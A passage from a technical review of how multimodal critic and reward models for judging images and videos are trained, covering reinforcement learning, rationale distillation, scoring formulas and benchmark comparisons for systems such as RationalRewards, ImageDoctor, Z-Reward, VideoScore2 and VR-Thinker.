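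Although the listener sees the images, it may not catch a false count, because it appears to be the same model that the critic started from and probably makes similar visual errors. If both models count four mugs where there are three, the listener will accept a critique based on the wrong count. Even a listener with more accurate vision might not penalize a false observation if the critique leads to the right image, since the reward depends only on the listener's confidence in that image.

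### Keeping the training from collapsing

R1-Reward also addresses a numerical problem. Zhang and colleagues started from Reinforce++, which is related to GRPO but normalises rewards over a whole batch instead of over critiques of the same pair. Training collapsed at around step 150, and the model then produced garbled text up to the length limit.

Zhang and colleagues identify the clipping rule as one cause. When the advantage is negative and a token has become much more likely, the minimum in the formula is the unclipped value. For example, if the advantage is −1 and the token's probability has risen from about 0.00005 to 0.90, the ratio ρ and the loss are both close to 20,000. Using the clipped value would have kept the loss just above 1. To prevent this, they first limit the ratio to between 0.001 and 1,000, a step they call pre-clip.

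The other cause is the normalisation. With only two possible verdicts, most critiques in a batch are soon right. If 255 critiques get a reward of 1 and one gets 0, the wrong one has an advantage of about −16 and can dominate the update. Their filter keeps training stable by setting every advantage beyond ±3 to zero. But with two reward levels, a wrong critique passes the −3 limit whenever more than 90% of the batch is right, so the filter then discards every wrong critique.

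Zhang and colleagues describe this as a weakness of GRPO too. But in groups of eight, the most extreme case is seven right critiques and one wrong, which gives the wrong one an advantage of −2.65, so the filter would never act on UnifiedReward-Think's groups.

In an ablation on VL-RewardBench, the cold-start model scored 64.8% overall. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.4% without pre-clip, 69.0% without the filter, and 71.9% with both. The score improved even though the critiques became about 15% shorter than the base model's.

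They also chose hard pairs for this stage, but used GPT-4o to identify them. A pair qualified if GPT-4o needed at least two attempts to match the label or failed three times. They ran GPT-4o at temperature 0, which makes repeated attempts nearly identical, so the number of attempts is a rough measure of difficulty. Many of the pairs that GPT-4o failed three times may also have wrong labels.

### Skipping the cold start

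*LLaVA-Critic-R1* starts from LLaVA-Critic's pairwise data and removes the reasons that GPT-4o wrote, with the aim of having the model work out its own way of comparing answers instead of reproducing GPT's criteria. The data keep the question, the image, the two answers and the preference, and the model may also declare a tie. GPT still influences the training, since most of the preferences come from GPT-4V's ratings.

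The team compared this with supervised training on the full 113,000 examples, reasons included, and with a combination of the two. All the models started from Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, and the ranges cover three choices of which parameters to train in the supervised stage:

| Training | VL-RewardBench | MM-RLHF test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7% | 71.8% |
| Supervised | 51.6 to 52.5% | 71.5 to 72.9% |
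| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 56.8 to 57.9% | 71.2 to 77.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 61.5% | 74.7% |

Supervised training hardly helped, even though the dataset was large. It is less clear whether to do it before reinforcement learning. Going straight to reinforcement learning gave better results on VL-RewardBench, but the best model trained with both stages was ahead on MM-RLHF. The MM-RLHF lead amounts to about four pairs if the test set has the 170 pairs described earlier, so the case for skipping the supervised stage is somewhat stronger. However, R1-Reward, which used a different algorithm, reported poor and unstable results without a supervised cold start.

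The same experiments show that learning to reason is different from learning to judge. Another project used reinforcement learning to train the same base model to answer visual questions, producing ThinkLite-VL-7B. This model scored 47.3% on VL-RewardBench, lower than the base model. Critic training on the 40,000 pairs raised its score to 59.8%.

### Learning to judge from text

All of these critics need labelled pairs with images or videos, which are scarce, while text preferences are plentiful. MSRL therefore trains a VLM to judge text first, then gradually moves to images.

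The model first imitated 40,000 written rationales about text answers, then trained with GRPO on 400,000 text preferences with its visual parts frozen. It then trained on about 20,000 visual examples in which captions by GPT-5 replaced the images or videos. In this stage, the model earned an extra reward of 0.2 for naming the type of task, such as "image generation", before it reasoned. The team mixed in some of the earlier text examples so that the model would not forget what it had learned.

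To move from captions to images, the team had the caption-trained model write several critiques of each example. They dropped critiques that disagreed with the majority verdict or broke the format, and kept the remaining one with the highest confidence. They then trained the model to produce the caption and this critique from the image. Finally, they trained it with GRPO on about 20,000 examples with real images and videos.

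With an 8-billion-parameter model, the macro average on VL-RewardBench was 75.9%. A verdict-only model trained on the same visual preferences scored 66.6%. That comparison changes several things at once, including the reasoning, the reinforcement learning and the text data, so the ablations say more:

| Version of MSRL (8B) | Macro average |
|---|---|
| Complete | 75.9% |
| Without the text stage | 68.8% |
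| Without GRPO on captions | 74.3% |
| Without the transfer from captions to images | 73.4% |
| Without GRPO on images and videos | 72.6% |

The text stage matters most, though removing it also removed the cold start. A model whose reinforcement learning used no images still scored 72.6%. Much of what a critic needs, such as weighing a factual error against better style, seems learnable without images.

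Text training helped the 8B model least on hallucination, as one might expect where judging depends on seeing. Compared with the verdict-only baseline, its accuracy rose by 18.2 points on general requests, 6.0 on reasoning and 3.7 on hallucination. In the 4B model, however, hallucination pairs improved most, by 15.1 points, so the breakdown doesn't establish what the models gained from it.

MSRL's final format requires the model to describe the image before it compares the candidates, but the reward covers only the format, the task name and the verdict. If the model describes four mugs when there are three, its reward stays the same unless the mistake changes the verdict.

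## How are critiques of generated images supervised?

Developers need people's reasons to supervise what a critique says about the images, rather than only its verdict and format, but most preference datasets don't include reasons. One solution is to tell a strong VLM which image won and have it generate a reason, as with LLaVA-Critic's pairwise data. Another is to ask people for more than a preference, for example by having them mark the flawed parts of an image or score it using a detailed rubric.

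### Treating the reason as a hidden variable

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RationalRewards*, work backwards from the preference. Their method, PARROT (Preference-Anchored Rationalization), treats the reason as a hidden variable, meaning something that the data don't record but that would account for what they do record. Let x be the request and the two images, y the human preference, and z a written rationale. A critic that writes a rationale before its verdict gives the human preference the probability

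P(y | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) × P(y | x, z),

where the sum runs over every rationale it could write. Nobody can compute a sum over all possible texts, so PARROT works with a quantity that never exceeds log P(y | x), the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

ELBO = E_{z∼q}[log P(y | x, z)] − KL(q(z | x, y) ‖ P(z | x)).

Here q is the distribution of rationales from a writer that has been shown the preference. The first term is high when those rationales lead to the right verdict. The KL term measures how far q is from the distribution of rationales the critic would write without seeing the preference. Training should therefore teach the critic to write rationales like those from q without being shown the preference.

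In the mug example, suppose the critic writes one of two rationales, each half the time. In one, it notes that image B has one mug too few, and then chooses A, the human choice, with probability 0.9. In the other, it praises the arrangement of the mugs in A, and then chooses A with probability 0.6. Overall, the critic chooses A with probability 0.75. If q puts all its probability on the rationale about the count, the ELBO is ln 0.9 − ln 2, or about −0.80. After training raises the share of critiques that mention the count to 90%, the ELBO is about −0.21 and the critic chooses A with probability 0.87.

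In practice, the method comes down to prompting, filtering and fine-tuning. The teacher is Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, an open VLM with 32 billion parameters. It receives the request, the images, a rubric and a line stating which image people preferred. It then compares the images on up to four aspects:

- text faithfulness, or how well the image follows the instruction
- image faithfulness, or how well an edit preserves the original (for edits only)
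- physical and visual quality
- text rendering, if the request asks for lettering

For each aspect, the teacher writes a justification, scores each image from 1 to 4 with decimals allowed, and names a winner. It ends with a summary.

To filter the rationales, Wang and colleagues show each one to the teacher again without the human preference and ask which image the text favours. They keep the rationale only if the answer matches that preference. About 72% pass, which reduces 80,000 pairs (30,000 of edited images and 50,000 of images generated from text) to about 57,600. An 8-billion-parameter student, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, then learns to write the remaining rationales from the request and images alone. Because the teacher doesn't change, minimising the KL term amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's rationales.

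### From comparing two images to scoring one

A critic trained only on comparisons often judges single images poorly because it has learned to rely on the contrast between two images. Wang and colleagues therefore have the teacher assess each image separately, with the pairwise rationale as a hint about which defects to look for. They instruct the teacher not to mention the hint and to write as if the judgment were its own. This produces about 98,000 pointwise examples, and they train the student on these and the pairwise examples together.

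Wang and colleagues name two ways this conversion can fail. The teacher may rank two images correctly but score both too high, or its score for one image may depend on the other image in the pair. If image A was compared with an image that had obvious faults, the hint will make A look good, and the student will learn a relative score as if it were absolute. The detailed rubric and the instruction to judge independently are meant to limit both problems. The reported accuracies come from pairwise comparisons, so they don't show how well these safeguards worked.

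### How accurate is RationalRewards?

The developers measured preference accuracy on three benchmarks (in percent):

| Model | Generated images (Multimodal RewardBench 2) | Edits (Multimodal RewardBench 2) | Edits (EditReward-Bench) | Generated images (GenAI-Bench) | Edits (GenAI-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B (untrained base) | 59.4 | 61.7 | 51.9 | 55.1 | 50.1 |
| Same base, imitating the teacher without PARROT | 57.4 | 65.6 | 56.8 | 59.3 | 62.8 |
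| RationalRewards (8B) | 64.2 | 70.3 | 66.2 | 69.8 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (the teacher) | 64.1 | 67.3 | 64.2 | 66.9 | 76.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 | 72.2 | 73.1 | 80.5 |

The student matches or beats a teacher four times its size, which is possible because the human labels contain information that the teacher lacks. Its lead on EditReward-Bench is only about three of 133 pairs. On GenAI-Bench's generated images, the paper lists UnifiedReward at 67.9%, behind RationalRewards. But UnifiedReward's developers reported 70.9% for it and 72.5% for UnifiedReward-Think, so the models' ranking depends on who ran the test.

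Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to PARROT's rationales because the version trained only to imitate the teacher scored 5 to 17 points lower. But that version was not trained on human preference labels, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the labels and rationales. Separating the two effects would require a verdict-only model trained on the same labels.

Their claim to need 10 to 20 times less data than comparable models is also doubtful. EditReward, a scalar model for edits, used 200,000 pairs, only two and a half times as many as PARROT started with. The larger ratio seems to rest on a count of over a million pairs for UnifiedReward. Its developers listed about 236,000 examples, though a later version may have used more.

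### Explanation or rationalisation?

Wang and colleagues consider a rationale explanatory if it contains enough information to predict the preference. This is a weaker requirement than giving the person's actual reason, so PARROT's rationales, like LLaVA-Critic's pairwise reasons, may not be the reasons behind the preference. If an annotator chose image A for its warm colours and never counted the mugs, the teacher can still correctly write that B has one mug too few.

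The rubric has no aspect for plain attractiveness, although visual quality includes composition. This makes the teacher likely to misstate why someone preferred an image. If they just liked it better, the teacher has to attribute the choice to a departure from the instruction, a physical flaw or bad lettering.

The filter can also pass false rationales. The first term of the ELBO depends on both the images and the rationale, but the published filter prompt contains only the instruction and the rationale. If people preferred image A and the teacher invents a crack in one of image B's mugs, the rationale still favours A and passes. Wang and colleagues report that the filter removes hallucinations, such as a sunset that is in neither image. But a text-only check can catch an invented detail only when it points to the wrong winner. The check is also easy, because the rationale already names a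 winner for each aspect.

Many of the 28% that failed must therefore be cases in which the teacher didn't argue clearly for the human choice. Wang and colleagues found that the teacher sometimes favoured the other image despite the hint, especially when the difference was subtle. Dropping these cases removes some wrong labels, but it also removes the pairs the student could have learned most from, in which people noticed something the teacher missed.

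The final training step offers some protection against invented flaws. If the teacher invents cracks at random, the student can't predict from the images when to mention one, so it learns little from those sentences. A consistent bias is more harmful. If the teacher always blames poor lighting when the duller image loses, the student can learn to do the same, and its verdicts may even become more accurate while its stated reasons are wrong. This may not matter much for choosing between images, but it would mislead someone who reads the critique to find out what to fix. To test for this bias, people would have to check the critique's claims against the image, or fix the named flaw and see whether preferences change.

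*Z-Reward*, discussed below, includes some evidence on reasons added after the score. One of its baselines, RewardDance, trains on scores followed by reasoning from a larger model. A 9-billion-parameter model trained this way had a preference accuracy of 78.2%, compared with 74.6% when trained on scores alone, but its correlation with human scores was slightly lower, at 0.518 rather than 0.530. Reasons that come too late to affect the score may still help a model rank images, without making its scores more accurate. The two training methods may differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive.

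### Marking flaws before scoring

People can also supply part of the critique directly. *ImageDoctor* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) trained a critic on human marks that show where an image goes wrong. The marks come from RichHF-18K, a dataset of about 18,000 generated images. Each image has two heatmaps, one for artifacts such as malformed hands and one for places where the image doesn't match the prompt. Each also has human scores for plausibility, fit to the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality.

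ImageDoctor is based on Qwen2.5-VL-3B and judges one image at a time. It first lists the coordinates of boxes around suspicious regions, then writes its reasoning, and finally gives four scores between 0 and 1. A small added decoder draws two heatmaps from the image and special tokens in ImageDoctor's output.

The critic first learned to predict scores directly, then to produce the whole sequence. Guo and colleagues derived the boxes for the second stage from the human heatmaps. They had no human-written reasons, so they used Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate some. It received the image, copies with the marked regions outlined, and the human scores, and had to write as though it had seen only the image. The critic's boxes and scores were therefore supervised by human annotations, while its reasons came from a model that had been given the answers, as in PARROT.

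Next came GRPO with a reward made of three parts:

R = R_grounding + R_score + R_heatmap.

For each of the four qualities, the score reward adds 1 − |predicted score − human score|, so a prediction of 0.8 where people gave 0.5 adds 0.7. The heatmap reward is similar but uses squared differences. The grounding reward is higher when the critic's boxes cover the marked regions, include little else and don't overlap. It is zero if the critic draws boxes on an image with no marks, or draws no boxes on an image with marks.

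Unlike a reward based only on the verdict, the grounding reward penalises some errors of observation. If ImageDoctor boxes a normal mug and overlooks a warped one, it loses reward even if its scores are right. But the reward doesn't cover what ImageDoctor writes about the region. ImageDoctor could box a six-fingered hand, describe it as having four fingers, and lose no reward as long as the scores and heatmaps stayed the same.

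Guo and colleagues measured Pearson correlation with human scores on RichHF-18K's test images. They compared ImageDoctor with RichHF, an earlier model trained on the same data, and gave both its published results and their own test of its released weights:

| Quality | RichHF, published | RichHF, tested by Guo and colleagues | ImageDoctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 0.693 | 0.704 | 0.727 |
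| Aesthetics | 0.600 | 0.636 | 0.681 |
| Fit to the prompt | 0.474 | 0.563 | 0.808 |
| Overall | 0.580 | 0.648 | 0.745 |
| Average | 0.586 | 0.638 | 0.741 |

The paper's main comparison uses the published average of 0.586. When the released weights are the baseline instead, the gain is about a third smaller but still clear. It is largest for fit to the prompt and small for plausibility, the quality most closely tied to visible artifacts.

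The ablations don't show that locating flaws caused the improvement in scores. Training on the full sequence raised the average correlation from about 0.66 to 0.720. Leaving out the boxes lowered it only to 0.714, and leaving out the written reasoning lowered it to 0.708. Some of the gain may come from the additional training. The finished model's correlation was 0.741 with reasoning and 0.729 when Guo and colleagues made it skip the reasoning.

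Boxes mattered more for the heatmaps. Without them, the correlation between predicted and human mismatch maps fell from 0.224 to 0.160. The finished model reached only 0.225 on these maps, compared with 0.571 on artifact maps. Guo and colleagues suggest that people disagree about which region counts as a mismatch. Omissions must be particularly hard to mark, because a missing object, such as a fourth mug, has no location in the image.

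ImageDoctor's training images also limit what it could learn, since most come from older generators such as Stable Diffusion XL. Newer generators may make different mistakes, and collecting new heatmaps is slow.

### Distilling the score without the text

*Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) collects carefully calibrated scores from people instead of reasons or marks. Annotators rate each generated image on fit to the prompt, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility, from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. Their guide has 15 to 20 example images for every whole score in each category. After scoring, they compare images with the same prompt and similar scores, and move some up or down by half a point. Other annotators then check the results.

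The reasons for a score are therefore mostly in the guide, which is too long to give to a model. Jin and colleagues estimate that its images alone would take up about 307,000 tokens. A 27-billion-parameter teacher has to learn the standard from the scores instead.

The teacher writes its reasoning ρ and then assigns a probability q(s) to each possible score s. Its score for the image is the average

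μ = Σ_s s × q(s | prompt, image, category, ρ).

If the probabilities are 0.2 for a score of 3, 0.7 for 4 and 0.1 for 5, the mean score μ is 3.9. Using only the most likely score would give 4 and hide the difference between this image and one with the same most likely score but a μ of 4.2.

Training uses a GRPO reward that is higher when μ is close to the human score and when the difference in μ between two images for the same prompt is close to the difference in their human scores. Additional loss terms supervise the score probabilities directly, pushing them in the same direction.

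The gap loss is lowest when the model's score gap matches the gap in people's scores, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the preferred image's lead grows. Suppose people scored two images half a point apart. If the model scores them 1.5 points apart in the same order, the Bradley-Terry loss is 0.20, lower than the 0.47 it would be for the correct gap. The gap loss is 0.25 for the exaggerated gap and zero for the correct one.

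A 9-billion-parameter student then learns to produce the teacher's score probabilities directly from the prompt and image. Its loss is

L = KL(q_teacher(s | prompt, image, category, ρ) ‖ q_student(s | prompt, image, category)).

If the student gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 where the teacher gave 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the loss is about 0.10, and training shifts probability from a score of 3 to a score of 4. The teacher's reasoning affects the target probabilities, but the student doesn't have to reproduce that reasoning. When judging, the student outputs one token, while the 9B models that reason write about 750.

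The developers tested these models on their own annotated images:

| Model | Writes reasoning first | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 27B, trained on human scores only | No | 81.4% |
| 27B teacher | Yes | 89.6% |
| 9B, trained on human scores only | No | 74.6% |
| 9B, trained like the teacher | Yes | 84.0% |
| 9B, with the teacher rating each token of its reasoning | Yes | 83.1% |
| 9B student, trained on the teacher's score probabilities | No | 88.6% |

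The student that learned to imitate the teacher's scores did better than the one that learned to reason like it. This suggests that a small critic may not need to write anything when judging if it was trained on the scores of a larger critic that reasoned. But Jin and colleagues did not distil a teacher that scores without reasoning, so some of the student's advantage could come from the teacher's size, or from learning a full set of probabilities instead of a single human score.

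It is also unclear how much the teacher's scores depend on its reasoning. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the direct loss terms can weaken the connection between the two in what they describe as a minority of cases, but they give no figure. All the accuracies come from an internal test set whose annotators followed the same guide as those who labelled the training data, so the model may agree less with people who use other standards.

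### What should an edit leave alone?

To judge an edited image, a critic needs the original as well as the result. If someone asks for one red mug to become blue, the critic has to check that the mug is now blue and that the other mugs, the shelf and the wall haven't changed. An edit that replaces the wall fails even if the image looks good and the mug is blue.

RationalRewards separately scores how well an edit preserves the original image, which it calls image faithfulness. An edit gets 4 if it preserves the relevant background, style, lighting and identity, 3 if it mishandles a few details, 2 if it loses or distorts key parts of the original, and 1 if it ignores or destroys them. This score overlaps with text faithfulness, where full marks also require no unrequested changes, so repainting a wall unprompted could lower both scores. The critic can't judge an edit by image faithfulness alone,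 because an editor that returns the original untouched does well on it.

Critics trained on other tasks don't necessarily judge edited images well. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025; a different team from Z-Reward's) tested many reward models on nine tasks. With ties excluded, UnifiedReward chose correctly on 68.9% of generated-image pairs but only 46.9% of edited-image pairs. GPT-4o did slightly better on edits (73.9%) than on generated images (69.6%), so edits aren't inherently harder to judge. UnifiedReward's training data contained no edits, which probably explains much of the difference.

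### Criteria that depend on the request

A fixed rubric applies the same standards to a product photograph and a surreal painting. In Omni-Reward's benchmark, every pair instead comes with a criterion in plain language, and the right answer depends on that criterion. For the two mug images, the right answer would be A if the criterion were "the picture must show the requested number" and B if it were "the picture should be as sharp as possible".

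Three doctoral students wrote the criteria and labelled the pairs. The team discarded 23% of the examples for invalid criteria, then 15% because the labels conflicted, leaving 3,725 pairs across text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest among the general-purpose models tested, at 76.7% without ties and 66.5% when "tie" was a possible answer.

To teach reward models to follow such criteria, Jin and colleagues took existing pairs of outputs and had GPT-4o write a criterion that would favour one of the two. Three other models checked that the label followed from the criterion. Like PARROT, this method produces a reason to fit a known winner. But here the reason is part of the question, so it only has to be true of the images and doesn't have to match anyone's original motive for choosing. The same pair can also appear with a criterion that reverses the choice.

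The team trained a scalar model on 317,000 pairs, including 69,000 with criteria. Removing the pairs with criteria lowered its overall accuracy, with ties, from 65.4% to 58.7%. The effect varied greatly by task:

| Task | All data | Without criteria data |
|---|---|---|
| Text answers | 75.3% | 54.9% |
| Answers about images | 60.2% | 49.8% |
| Generated images | 58.4% | 59.1% |
| Edited images | 59.0% | 53.7% |

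The criteria data made almost no difference for generated images, even though about 17,000 of the examples involved such images. The model may have learned to follow criteria mainly in text, or it may follow them but fail to detect the relevant details in the images.

Jin and colleagues also trained a critique-writing model with GRPO, using 10,000 examples and only the verdict as supervision. Its accuracy without ties was 71.2% on generated images and 55.6% on edits, up from 65.5% and 50.7% for its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The scalar model scored 67.1% on images and 65.7% on edits. The two models had different base models and were trained on very different amounts of data, so the results don't show whether writing a critique helps a model apply a criterion.

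Users rarely state their criteria, so a critic may have to infer them. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (2026) introduces UnifiedReward-Flex, which adapts its criteria to the prompt and to what the images show. It is first trained to imitate another model's reasoning, then trained with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes preferred texts more likely than rejected ones. Adapting the criteria could make judgments fit the request better, but the critic can also choose criteria that favour the image it was already likely to score higher, which is harder with a fixed rubric.

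### Interleaved text and images

Some outputs, such as illustrated recipes, mix text and pictures. A critic has to judge how the parts fit together as well as each part, because pictures that score well separately may still not match the text or each other. In a recipe, each picture should show the step described beside it, and the bowl should look the same from one picture to the next.

Multimodal RewardBench 2 tests sequences of mixed text and images, and RationalRewards takes its scoring aspects from that benchmark's taxonomy, but Wang and colleagues trained and tested their critic only on single generated images and edits. ImageDoctor and Z-Reward also judge one image at a time, and none of Omni-Reward's nine tasks has mixed text and images as its output. Image faithfulness could be a starting point because it already compares one picture with another. However, the pictures in a recipe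 are supposed to change from step to step, so the critic would have to infer from the text which changes are correct.

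## What changes when the output is a video?

A video critic has to judge what happens between frames as well as what is in them. Suppose someone asks for a video of a hand placing a fourth red mug on a shelf. Every frame could be a good picture, with three mugs early on and four later, but the video would still fail if the fourth mug appeared from nowhere. The hand might also move in jerks, a mug might turn orange halfway through, or the mug might hang in the air after the hand lets go. A critic that looks at one frame at a time can miss all of these faults.

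Developers divide up motion, consistency over time and physical plausibility in different ways. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes six reward models, which cover visual quality, fit to the prompt, amount of motion, coherence of motion, consistency of human movement and physical plausibility. The training also penalises artificial slow motion, using an estimate of how fast the action would unfold at 24 frames a second. Without this penalty, a generator might score well on smoothness just by slowing everything down.

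Physical plausibility is the hardest of these to score. The survey *Video Generation Models* (2026) lists several sources of supervision for it, including physical quantities that a program can check, learned physics reward models and geometric consistency. One such reward model, PhysicsRM, scores whether each object stays stable and whether objects interact plausibly.

### How many frames can a critic take in?

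A VLM converts each frame into tokens, and these soon outnumber the tokens of the critique. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VR-Thinker*, put the cost at roughly 500 tokens per frame. For two ten-second clips at 2 frames a second, that gives

2 clips × 10 seconds × 2 frames = 40 frames, and 40 × 500 = 20,000 tokens.

One round of VR-Thinker's written reasoning usually takes fewer than 400. At the same cost per frame, other sampling rates give these totals for the two clips:

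| Sampling | Frames in total | Time between frames | Visual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four frames per clip | 8 | 2.5 seconds | 4,000 |
| 2 frames a second | 40 | 0.5 seconds | 20,000 |
| 5 frames a second | 100 | 0.2 seconds | 50,000 |
| 24 frames a second | 480 | 0.04 seconds | 240,000 |

VR-Thinker starts with four frames per clip. *WorldPhy* (2026), a benchmark of physical plausibility in robot videos, gives general-purpose VLMs five frames per second of video, up to 128 frames.

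The time between frames limits which faults a critic can detect. If a mug vanishes for half a second, sampling at 2 frames a second will catch it in one frame. Four frames spread over ten seconds would have a one in five chance of catching it.

In *VideoScore2*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2025) sampled videos at 2 frames a second, arguing that most physical faults last longer than half a second. When they trained versions of their critic on 17,000 examples at 2, 4 and 8 frames a second, the scores exactly matched the human score 46.9%, 46.9% and 48.1% of the time. Giving the finished critic more frames at judging time lowered the rate of exact matches from 44.4% at 2 frames a second to 43.1% at 4 and 40.0% at 8. That critic had been trained at 2 frames a second, so the drop may only reflect unfamiliar input.

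Wang and colleagues found something similar with UnifiedReward-Think. Its accuracy on VideoGen-RewardBench, excluding ties, was 79.1% with 8 frames, 79.8% with 32 and 78.7% with 256, which was too many to fit in a single GPU's memory. The extra frames may still contain useful evidence that these models fail to pick out from so much input.

### VideoScore2: three scores and a rationale

VideoScore2 judges one video at a time on three dimensions:

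- visual quality, which includes clarity, smoothness and steady brightness
- text alignment, or how well the video shows the subjects, actions and events in the prompt
- physical and common-sense consistency, or whether anything in it looks abnormal or impossible

The dataset contains 27,168 videos made by more than 20 generators from 2,933 prompts, most of them between one and six seconds long. Fifteen annotators gave each video a whole-number score from 1 to 5 on each dimension and added short comments, such as "Low resolution, brightness is unstable". They saw ten videos for the same prompt in a row, which made it easier to score consistently.

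The comments were too short to teach a critic to reason, so He and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 expand them. Claude received sampled frames and the comments, but not the human scores, and wrote an analysis with its own scores. If its score was within one point of the human score, the team kept the human score. If the two differed by two points, the team averaged them, and if they differed by more, Claude scored the video again. Among the 14,853 scores the team examined, about 14% differed by two points and were therefore averaged.

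GPT-5-mini then edited each analysis to agree with the final scores, for example by changing "slight blur" to "noticeable blur". Its instructions included the analysis and the scores but no frames, so it did not check either against the video.

The supervised stage trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write these analyses and scores. GRPO followed, with eight outputs per video and a reward that depends on how close the three scores are to the labels:

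| Match with the three labels | Reward |
|---|---|
| All three exact | 1 |
| Two exact, one off by a point | 0.7 |
| One exact, two off by a point | 0.4 |
| All three off by a point | 0.1 |
| Any score off by two points or more | 0 |

If the labels are 4, 3 and 2, an output of 5, 4 and 3 gets a reward of 0.1, while 4, 3 and 4 gets none despite two exact scores. Random scores would match all three labels and get full reward once in 125 attempts on average, whereas a random choice between two videos is right half the time.

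### Reading out the score

Whole-number scores produce many ties, so He and colleagues use the model's probabilities to get finer ones. They take the most likely score ŝ and multiply it by its share of the probability:

score = ŝ × p(ŝ) / (p(1) + p(2) + p(3) + p(4) + p(5)).

VideoScore2's formula differs from the average that Z-Reward uses. With probabilities of 0.2 for a score of 3, 0.7 for 4 and 0.1 for 5, the average is 3.9, but VideoScore2's formula gives 4 × 0.7 = 2.8. Uncertainty always lowers the result, even when the probability is split between 4 and 5. A video rated 3 with a probability of 0.95 gets 2.85, so it ranks above the first video, whose most likely score is 4.

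The formula's finer scores still helped where ties were the problem. On preference pairs from T2VQA-DB, a dataset of human quality ratings, accuracy with ties was 50.6% with the formula and 30.2% with whole numbers. But on the team's own test set, where the task is to reproduce a human score, whole numbers did slightly better (45.8% against 44.5%).

### How well does VideoScore2 match people?

On 500 held-out videos, 44.4% of VideoScore2's scores matched the label exactly and 90.8% were within a point. The best earlier model, an updated version of VideoScore, reached 38.4% and 86.8%. Most of the improvement was in visual quality and text alignment. On physical consistency, VideoScore2 scored 39.1% and the earlier model 38.9%, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their model still struggles with physics and common sense.

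They also tested it on four outside benchmarks, where its average of 50.4% was the highest. But on VideoGen-RewardBench it chose the right video in only 63.7% of pairs without ties, while VideoReward, the scalar model from *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, reached 73.7%. That paper also introduced the benchmark, so the benchmark's definitions of quality may suit VideoReward better.

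The cold start also had mixed effects. Without it, the critic trained by reinforcement learning scored much lower on the team's own test set (36.7% against 44.5%) but higher on both outside sets of preference pairs, by 3.0 and 3.9 points. Learning the annotators' scale seems to have helped the model reproduce scores more than choose between videos.

### One judgment by VR-Thinker

VR-Thinker compares two videos and can request frames beyond those it was first given. Wang and colleagues give the full text of one judgment, for the prompt "a girl is walking forward, camera moves down". The model receives four evenly spaced frames from each video and the total number of frames available.

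1. It summarises what it sees. Video 1 shows a girl walking through a park while the camera moves down towards her legs. Video 2 shows an empty street.
2. It reasons that the girl in Video 2 might appear only in frames that the sampling skipped. Its provisional answer favours Video 1 on text alignment, visual quality and overall, and calls motion quality a tie, with the lowest of three confidence levels.
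3. It calls a frame-selection tool and asks for frames 24, 28, 32, 36, 84, 88, 92 and 96. Four of these come from each video, and they lie much closer together than the original frames.
4. It summarises the new frames. The girl's legs move naturally from one frame to the next, and the street is still empty.
5. It gives its final answer, which favours Video 1 on every dimension, including motion.

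The developers present this as an example of excessive caution, because the first eight frames already settled the overall preference. Still, the extra frames let the model judge the girl's walk, which it had left undecided.

If every request added eight frames permanently, the input would keep growing. VR-Thinker instead keeps retrieved frames for a limited number of rounds, one by default, and relies on its written summaries after that. The original frames remain. The number of visual tokens is approximately

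(initial frames + rounds kept × frames per request) × tokens per frame,

or (8 + 1 × 8) × 500 = 8,000, however many rounds the model takes. Keeping the frames from five requests would take 24,000. The saving has a price, because a summary can't answer a question about a detail that the model didn't write down. The model would have to request the frame again.

### Training VR-Thinker to look again

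For the cold start, GPT-4o wrote about 1,200 judgments in the required format, including frame requests. Wang and colleagues kept a judgment only if its overall choice and its choices on all three dimensions matched the human labels. They then used rejection sampling on a larger set of pairs, with the same filter. More data helped up to a point in this second stage, but 40,000 examples made the final model worse, perhaps because its outputs had become too uniform for reinforcement learning to improve.

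The third stage was GRPO. Half of the accuracy reward comes from the overall choice and half from the share of dimensions judged correctly. The team argues that including the dimensions makes lucky answers rarer. With three possible answers (Video 1, Video 2 or a tie) and 70% accuracy, they estimate that 15% of judgments are right without the model having found the key evidence. Adding three dimensions gives 3⁴ = 81 possible answers and lowers the estimate to 0.4%. This assumes that a model without the evidence picks at random among all 81. But a model that picks Video 1 overall and on every dimension will often be right on several dimensions together, and a lucky overall choice still earns half of the accuracy reward.

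Another reward encourages useful second looks. It equals 0.2 times the gain in accuracy reward between the first answer and the last. If the labels favour Video 1 on every count, the first answer about the walking girl earns 0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3, or 0.83, and the final one earns 1, so the bonus is about 0.03. Calling everything a tie at first would have raised the bonus to 0.2. The team suspects that stronger versions of this reward taught the model to start that way.

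A judgment that requests frames also gets a small bonus if fewer than 20% of the sampled judgments for that pair request them. With eight samples per pair, the bonus applies only when exactly one judgment requests frames, and it adds about 0.04.

### What did the extra frames achieve?

The developers compared VR-Thinker with other 7-billion-parameter critics. These are accuracies without ties:

| Model | GenAI-Bench (video) | VideoGen-RewardBench | MJ-Bench-Video |
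|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward | 76.8% | 78.6% | 69.5% |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 80.4% | 79.1% | 71.9% |
| VR-Thinker | 82.3% | 80.5% | 75.6% |

VR-Thinker's lead on the first two benchmarks is doubtful, because UnifiedReward-Think reports the same scores, 82.3% and 80.5%, for its own model. The lead is larger on MJ-Bench-Video. The 8,700 training pairs from the same source as that benchmark don't explain it, since leaving them out lowered the score by only half a point.

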